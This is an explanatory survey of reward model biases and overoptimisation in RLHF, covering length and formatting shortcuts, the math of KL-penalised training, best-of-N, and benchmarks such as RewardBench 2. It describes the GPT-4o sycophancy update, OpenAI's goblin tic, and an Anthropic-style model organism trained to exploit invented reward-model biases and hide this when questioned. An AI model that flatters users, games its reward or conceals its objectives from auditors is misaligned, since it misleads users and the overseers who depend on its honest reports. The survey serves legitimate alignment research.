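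On open-ended requests, the length correction improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models, according to a judge that adjusts for length. For the fifth, AllenAI's model, the corrected choices won 46% of comparisons against the original ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore lists the method among published corrections that made results worse in at least one setting.

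### Training against several shortcuts at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to prevent shortcuts during training instead. Their method, PRISM, first measures possible shortcuts in every response. Simple counts give the length and the variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery on a scale from 0 to 10. The training loss for a pair then becomes, in simplified form,

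loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between scores and shortcut features).

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K means similar pairs need a wider score gap to reach the same loss, so they have more influence on training. The shortcuts can't explain the labels of these pairs. The second term discourages scores that rise or fall with a feature across a batch of responses. For example, a correlation of 0.6 with length adds 0.36 to the sum. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ never exceeded 0.1.

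Features are often correlated, which is one reason to treat several of them together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 language-model replies to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, in the view of other users. Replies that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalizing length alone could reward flattery.

RM-Bench is a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more polished styles. PRISM's scores on it had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but they evidently still depended on presentation. PRISM was 90.6% accurate on the easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, and only 46.9% accurate on the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one. Five of the 12 other reward models tested did better on the hard pairs, although PRISM had the highest average accuracy, at 71.0% compared with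 70.1% for the next best.

Correlations calculated over many prompts can miss this kind of dependence. A reward model might favour long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, so that the two tendencies cancel out. Fein and colleagues found an example when they tested another team's earlier length correction. It reduced the average size of the overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, but among responses to the same prompt, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

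PRISM also depends on its list of features. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly criticises many existing methods because they can only act on shortcuts specified in advance. PRISM's list even includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, qualities that people often want a reward model to recognise.

### When a preference for length or structure is legitimate

Removing every correlation between score and formatting is the wrong goal, because the best format depends on the request. Someone who asks how to reset a router will probably find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph, while someone who asks for help with a condolence letter probably won't want bullet points. A reward model whose scores were unaffected by lists would serve both people badly.

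*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to reduce length bias, but notes that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. The true correlation between length and preference may therefore be above zero. Across RewardBench 2, AllenAI's reward model gave higher scores to longer responses (a correlation of 0.37), even though it penalised padding in the maths test. The correlation alone can't show whether the longer responses were padded or contained more useful information.

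Counterfactual pairs offer better evidence because they keep the content the same, so people can say whether they want the feature itself. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. That preference seems worth learning, at least for the short questions in the test. The models also preferred vague answers, but people did not share that preference.

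A reward model can also over-reward formatting that people do prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people choose a list over an otherwise identical answer 90% of the time, the list should score 2.2 points higher. A reward model that added 5 points would predict a 99% preference, and the excess could lift a well-formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one. The tests by Fein and colleagues check whether presentation can outweigh correctness in this way.

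Even a legitimate preference can cause problems once a policy trains on it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content, so it may add lists and bold text to answers that don't need them.

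## How policy training turns scoring errors into behaviour

If a reward model slightly overrates a habit, a policy trained against it can show that habit in most of its responses. A short calculation gives the size of the change for the KL-penalised objective.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model:

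Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) is the starting model's. Because r(y) equals β × log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, the starting model reweighted by e^(r/β).

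Suppose the starting model has a verbal tic, such as opening with "Great question", in 1% of its responses. The reward model gives these responses an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points, but otherwise they score like the rest. The error looks minor, since a gap of 0.5 predicts that people would choose the version with the tic 62% of the time instead of 50%. With β = 0.1, however, training to the optimum multiplies the weight of those responses by e^(0.5/0.1), or 148. Their new share is

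(0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) = 0.60.

The tic therefore goes from 1% of responses to 60%. The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Factor e^(0.5/β) | Share of responses with the tic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Training in rounds can have the same effect as lowering β. Some methods, such as that of Ackermann and colleagues, measure the KL penalty from the latest policy after each round. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns image generators, shows that the factors from each round multiply if the reward stays fixed. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1, and the tic would reach 1.6% after the first round and 60% after the tenth. Ackermann and colleagues also retrain the reward model at each stage, which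 can correct an error before it compounds.

Real training only approximates the optimum. Developers often stop well before reaching it, and the speed of training depends partly on how much the scores vary among the policy's responses. The policy learns only from responses it has sampled. A run that samples 100,000 responses will include about 1,000 with a tic that occurs in 1% of responses, but probably none with a flaw that occurs once in a million. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt.

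### Why overrating does more harm than underrating

If the reward model gave the tic an undeserved penalty of 0.5 points instead of a bonus, its share at β = 0.1 would fall from 1% to 0.007%. An underrated kind of response can lose only the share it started with, here 1%, whereas an overrated kind can displace all other responses.

Underrating is more serious when the underrated responses are the only good ones. For example, if a reward model scores refusals too low, training can stop the policy from refusing dangerous requests, where refusal is the right response. Only differences in score matter, so lowering the scores of 99% of responses by 0.5 points has the same effect as raising the other 1% by 0.5 points.

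*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for best-of-N. The paper studies reward models that score each step of a solution, but the theorem applies to any scorer that passes or fails a response. Suppose 20% of responses are correct, and the scorer passes all of them along with 10% of the wrong ones. With enough samples, at least one response will almost always pass, and best-of-N picks at random among those that do. Its accuracy can never exceed 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08), or about 71%, however many responses the model writes.

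Now suppose the scorer rejects every wrong response but also half of the correct ones. Each response has a 10% chance of passing, and any that passes is correct, so accuracy with 50 samples is above 99%. Rejecting correct responses slows the search, but accepting wrong ones limits the accuracy it can reach. The reward models that Agrawal and colleagues examined mostly made the second, more harmful kind of error. Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones.

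Rarity gives less protection than one might expect. An overrated kind of response that starts with a share ε reaches half of the policy's output when its bonus is

β × log((1 − ε) / ε).

At β = 0.1, the required bonus is 0.46 points for a flaw that appears in 1% of responses and 1.38 points for a flaw that appears once per million responses. Making the flaw 10,000 times rarer only triples the bonus.

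*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation in a simplified model with one good response and many rare, overrated bad ones. The scorer's average error on the starting model's responses is tiny, and labelling more of them is an inefficient way to find the problem. Experts who check 1,000 of them have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs once in a million responses. The paper proposes choosing responses for labelling partly by how likely the trained model would be to produce them, and tests this on clinical notes.

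### Rare high scores can outweigh the average

Even a reward model that usually ranks good responses above bad ones can push a policy toward the bad ones. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the change in how often a behaviour occurs follows from the best policy:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting model's rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average over responses that don't. The behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. Both averages use exponentiated scores, so a few very high scores can dominate them when β is small.

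Suppose a user states a false belief. Half of the starting model's responses agree with the user and half correct the mistake. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives 99% of the agreeing responses a score of 0 and the other 1% a score of 2. A randomly chosen correction outscores a randomly chosen agreeing response 99% of the time, so the reward model would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

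| How the reward model steers the responses | Share that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| No use of the reward model | 50% |
| KL-penalised training, β = 1 | 28% |
| KL-penalised training, β = 0.1 | 99.5% |
| Best of 16 | 8% |
| Best of 1,000 | 99% |

With mild optimisation, the reward model reduces agreement, as its designers would hope. With strong optimisation, the few responses it overrates are chosen most often. A developer who tested only best-of-16 sampling would see a large improvement and no sign of the reversal.

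Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a language model write 64 responses to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then divided the questions into those where agreement scored higher on average and those where correction did. Using best-of-N with a larger N made agreement more common in the first group and less common in the second. The average score therefore predicted the direction of the change in these tests. The reversal in the example above may need more extreme scores than public reward models usually give. The scored responses came from explicit instructions to agree or correct, so they may differ from what a policy would write without those instructions.

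### The rise and fall of the true reward

To see when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to compare the reward model's scores with human judgements of quality. Collecting enough human labels throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

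The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

gold score with best-of-N = d × (a − b × d),

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (a − b × log d).

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gold score has risen by 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses (KL is calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N). At d = 5, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for N up to 60,000.

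Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

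Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same with or without it. Stopping training early would have had much the same effect. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in gold score. Suppose true quality and scoring noise both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average will then be only 2 points better on average, but higher scores will still go with better responses. For the gold score to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the training data, for example when a reward model extends a preference for longer answers too far.

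The experiment leaves out labelling errors because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. If human labels were biased, the score on held-out labels could keep improving while the responses got worse.

### What later experiments kept and changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found similar declines in DPO and related methods at high KL divergences. They often began before the policy had completed one pass through the preference data.

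Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for the effect of more preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one using newer and larger models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained on its labels had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score best-of-N could reach with each reward model.

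The peak gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm, 80.3% for a square root and 57.1% for a straight line. The top two fits are too close to firmly establish the exact formula, but both show very slow growth, with returns that diminish quickly. Doubling the square root of the logarithm from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

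Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple selection problem. The true quality of the possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the policy uses comparisons to pick a good one. They prove that its average gain can be at most

s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6. Raising K from 4 to 7.6 lifts the limit from 2.8 to 3.9 standard deviations, but raising it further changes nothing. The developer would need more comparisons before it was worth letting the policy move further.

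This limit predicts that the gain will level off, but not that it will fall, so it doesn't replace Gao and colleagues' account of why further optimisation does damage. The researchers also did not train a policy. They used best-of-N, and also applied the formula for the best policy directly to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The pattern held when they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. They did not test it with human labels, whose errors are often systematic.

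### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT had a habit much like the verbal tic in the first example. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company noticed it in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team investigating the model's verbal tics to include them. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

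The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

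The Nerdy personality's instructions explained some of this, but the word had become more common from one model to the next, so the team suspected the training. They compared how the various reward signals had scored responses to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

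That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit also appeared without them. The team tracked both settings during training, and mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The formula for the best policy would not predict this, because it calculates the optimum for each prompt separately. In a real network, a change that makes goblins more likely in one setting can also make them more likely in others.

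The habit could also spread through reused data. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses that an earlier model wrote. If the earlier model mentions goblins, the later one learns from examples that contain them, even if no reward favours goblins any longer. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

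OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered the words out of training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblin mentions.

The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI has not described an experiment in which it trained the same model with and without the reward. It calls the flawed reward one of "many small incentives" that shaped the model. It has not said how large the bonus for creature words was, or whether the scorer was an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs. The 76.2% figure measures how consistently the reward favoured creature words across datasets, so one can't use it in the formula to calculate how common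 the words should have become.

The case also shows how long a harmless-looking error can go unnoticed. Mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer wrong, and OpenAI notes that the habit did not cause the sudden drop in a test score that usually points to a fault. Employees and users noticed it because the word was odd, and a similar bonus for a more ordinary phrase would have been harder to spot.

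### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update a year earlier. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. These included an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of more recent data. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

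Changing the weights on two rewards can make a policy more flattering even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a frank one, while the reward from user ratings scores it 0.5 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 80% and the user ratings 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.14 points lower overall. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum then reduces its probability relative to the frank reply to about a quarter of the starting value. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores 0.10 points higher, and its relative probability rises to 2.7 times the starting value. Testing each reward separately would not reveal this difference, because only the weights have changed.

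User ratings may be especially prone to this problem. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that a reward model will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. Someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that confirms it, whereas an independent labeller may not share the mistake. The conjecture would apply to thumbs ratings in ChatGPT, which come from the person who wrote the prompt.

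Before launch, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial judged the model partly by thumbs ratings and by which responses users preferred, so it shared the weakness of the new reward. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

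The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it had been wrong to launch the update. It said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure.

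This account comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. OpenAI has not published the reward weights or a test that removed only the user ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that puts more emphasis on commercial motives. According to the investigation, OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to increase how much people used it. The two accounts are compatible, since rewarding what users like can also increase use.

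### A model trained to exploit invented biases

In the goblin and flattery cases, the policy learned particular habits that its rewards favoured. More worryingly, a policy could learn to do whatever a reward model overrates, including things it was never rewarded for doing. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with this tendency for a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

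Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They first fine-tuned the model on documents that presented 52 fictitious biases of reward models as facts. *Diff Mining* (2026), which later studied such a model, lists some of these biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and to Spanish responses that mention a colour.

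The researchers then trained the model to act on this information. They sampled several responses to each prompt, used a language model to count how many of the relevant biases each response exploited, and applied DPO to pairs of one high-count and one low-count response. As in the original study, they held out five biases by removing every example where any of them applied. Finally, they trained the model to conceal this behaviour when questioned.

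Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each of ten biases, five from the training set and the five they had held out. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often, even though it had learned about the held-out biases only from the documents and had been rewarded for exploiting the others. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses without the low-scoring ones for comparison generalised less well to the held-out biases.

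The model also became good at hiding the behaviour. Before the last stage, an automated questioner could often get it to mention reward model biases. Afterwards, the model almost never mentioned them, even when the questioner knew which biases to ask about. However, the researchers found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases and when it processed the documents describing them. This suggests that the model had connected the separate habits, although the same feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text.

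The experiment shows that a language model can apply information about its scorer to cases that its training never rewarded, but not that ordinary training leads to this. The researchers gave the model a list of biases, rewarded it directly for exploiting them, and then trained it to hide this. An ordinary policy receives only scores. Its pretraining data may include some papers about reward models, but nothing as complete or as consistently rewarded as the invented documents.

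The goblins also spread beyond the setting that the reward applied to, but a simpler explanation is that the model carried the same habit into new conversations, which required no information about the reward. To show that ordinary training had produced something like the constructed model, researchers would need to find a policy exploiting a flaw that its rewards had never favoured, and rule out existing habits and reused training data as explanations.

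## Accuracy benchmarks and what they predict

Before training a policy, developers can test a reward model on responses whose correct order they know. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing gives about 50%.

Accuracy depends only on which of the two responses scores higher. A reward model that puts the chosen response 0.01 points ahead gets the same credit as one that puts it 5 points ahead, although the two models would train a policy very differently. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, and it covers only the kinds of responses in the test. If the labels are people's votes, even an excellent reward model will fall well short of 100%, because people disagree.

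### RewardBench 2

The original RewardBench, the first widely used test of this kind, took its prompts from existing tests of language models. Developers often use those tests to evaluate the finished policy too, so the reward model's score and the policy's score were not independent. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and checked them for overlap with 20 common tests.

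The new version is also harder. In all but one domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would score 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Part of this drop is expected because the model must get three comparisons right instead of one. If its errors were independent, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would put the right response first for 0.9³, or 73%, of prompts.

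The last column of the table gives the results of the highest-scoring model in the published comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them subtle | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
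| Maths | 183 | Wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies where it should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Drifts from the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

One maths prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The right response calls it acute and scalene, and the three wrong ones call it obtuse.

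The overall score, 84.1 for this model, is an unweighted average of the six domains, so one Ties question counts almost five times as much as one Focus question. Scores in the smaller domains are also imprecise, and a score of 66% on 160 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Because each safety question compares one refusal with three compliant responses, a reward model that favoured refusals indiscriminately would score very well in that domain.

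### Questions with several right answers

The Ties questions test whether a reward model arbitrarily scores some right answers above others. One question, which asks for a colour of the rainbow, has seven right answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers that people like equally should get equal scores, and every right answer should score above any wrong one.

The Ties score combines two checks. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. The table applies both checks to invented scores from three reward models for only four answers.

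| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Green | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Violet | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **Lowest right answer minus wrong answer** | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| **Highest right answer minus lowest right answer** | 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Model 1 passes both checks. Model 2 scores every right answer above brown, but its margin for red over violet is eight times its margin for violet over brown. Model 3 fails both checks because it scores brown above violet.

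Even a reward model that passes an accuracy benchmark can make a policy repetitive. At β = 0.1, Model 1's slightly higher score for red than for violet would multiply the policy's odds of choosing red over violet by 55.

### Picking responses and training policies

A benchmark is useful to developers if it predicts how well a reward model will perform in use. Malik and colleagues tested this first for best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The average quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

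The researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many of their 16 attempts right that a reward model's pick revealed little about how well it judges responses. The benchmark score may therefore matter less to a developer choosing among responses from a strong model.

They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an AllenAI model fine-tuned on example answers. Before PPO, this model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

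| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model line as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Same model line, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

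RewardBench 2 scores predicted which reward models would do a poor job, but among the nine decent ones in the first row, a higher score did not lead to a better policy. Their scores spanned 19 points, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were among the worst for PPO. The top one, at 72.9, also made the best selections of all 17 in the best-of-N test, yet PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A reward model that was trained on reversed labels and scored 42.0 produced a larger gain. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model, so sharing a pretrained base was not enough to prevent the poor PPO results. These results persisted when the researchers repeated the runs with a smaller KL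 penalty.

These experiments used a single starting policy. The table also reports the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any overoptimisation later in training.

### When people vote on the trained policies

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a closer link between accuracy and training results. The benchmark contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program or answer key can mark as right or wrong.

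To check what the benchmark predicts, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to choose among responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes on them. Accuracy on the benchmark's human votes predicted the Arena results better than any other measure they tried, including several that tested whether a reward model could rank whole language models correctly.

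A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the final results better than its average did. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers summarised each reward model by a score near the bottom of its range across categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, so a strong average offers little protection.

In the experiment, training with four of the nine reward models produced policies that people rated no higher than the original Llama. On the benchmark's harder prompts, a baseline that simply favours longer responses matched 59.8% of votes, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The best conventional reward model matched 66.6%.

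The training method probably explains part of the difference from the PPO results. In this version of DPO, the reward model only chose among existing responses, much as in best-of-N. The size of its score gaps made no difference, and the policy could not search for new responses that the reward model overrated.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

In reinforcement learning, the gaps between responses' scores determine how strongly each response affects the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, the average squared distance between the score of each of a policy's responses to a prompt and the mean score of those responses.

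Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, equally often. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another ranks B and C in the wrong order but gives the responses clearly different scores.

| Response | True quality | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
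| **Pairs in the correct order** | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In a simple version of training without a KL penalty, the logarithm of a response's weight grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. For A, that rate is ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003 with the accurate model and ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.17 with the other, 50 times as fast. Training with the less accurate model wrongly lowers B's weight instead of C's, but the average true quality of the policy's responses still initially rises 25 times as fast as with the accurate model.

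Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would fix the low variance here, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low on that scale if most of a reward model's range separates sensible text from gibberish that the policy never writes.

The training time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the variance of the rewards for the policy's responses, raised to the power −⅓. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. The same reward model can also separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the rewards matters.

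The researchers tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the standard of true quality. They compressed that model's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones.

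After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only seven reward functions, one of which the researchers had designed to train slowly. In a separate test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policies.

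The experiment also showed how much accuracy depends on who wrote the test responses. The table compares two of the five ordinary reward models.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on existing dataset | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset only | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The policy's responses only | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first reward model would do 13 points better on a benchmark made from the existing dataset, although it was worse at judging the responses it would have to score during training.

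### Making accuracy more informative

Some ranking mistakes do little harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that training usually makes a response less likely if it scores below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. The order is wrong, but training will still tend to discourage the worse response. If the scores were 1.2 and 1.5, both above the average, training would promote the worse response more strongly than the better one.

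They therefore proposed a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if every wrong response scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

Another approach is to check the reasons behind a choice, which is possible with generative reward models because they write an explanation before choosing a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, and trained the same policy with each. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed while the reward continued to rise.

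A reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reason, for example by preferring a comforting reply because of its bullet points. When RRM-32B chose the right response on RewardBench 2 questions, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B, a difference that the accuracy scores did not show. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy on these questions correlated at 0.38 with the policy's final performance. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they counted only correct choices with matching reasons.

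The improvement is striking, but it comes from a few related reward models, and one collapsed run can dominate a sample that small. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. The method also can't test ordinary reward models, because they produce only a number.

### Preferences that belong to one person

General benchmarks use the same ranking of responses for every user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) instead contains 2,830 pairs of responses built around what particular users wanted from an answer. For each pair, a language model wrote one response to meet the user's criteria and another to avoid them. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its strongest subject area. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 scored between 67% and 72%.

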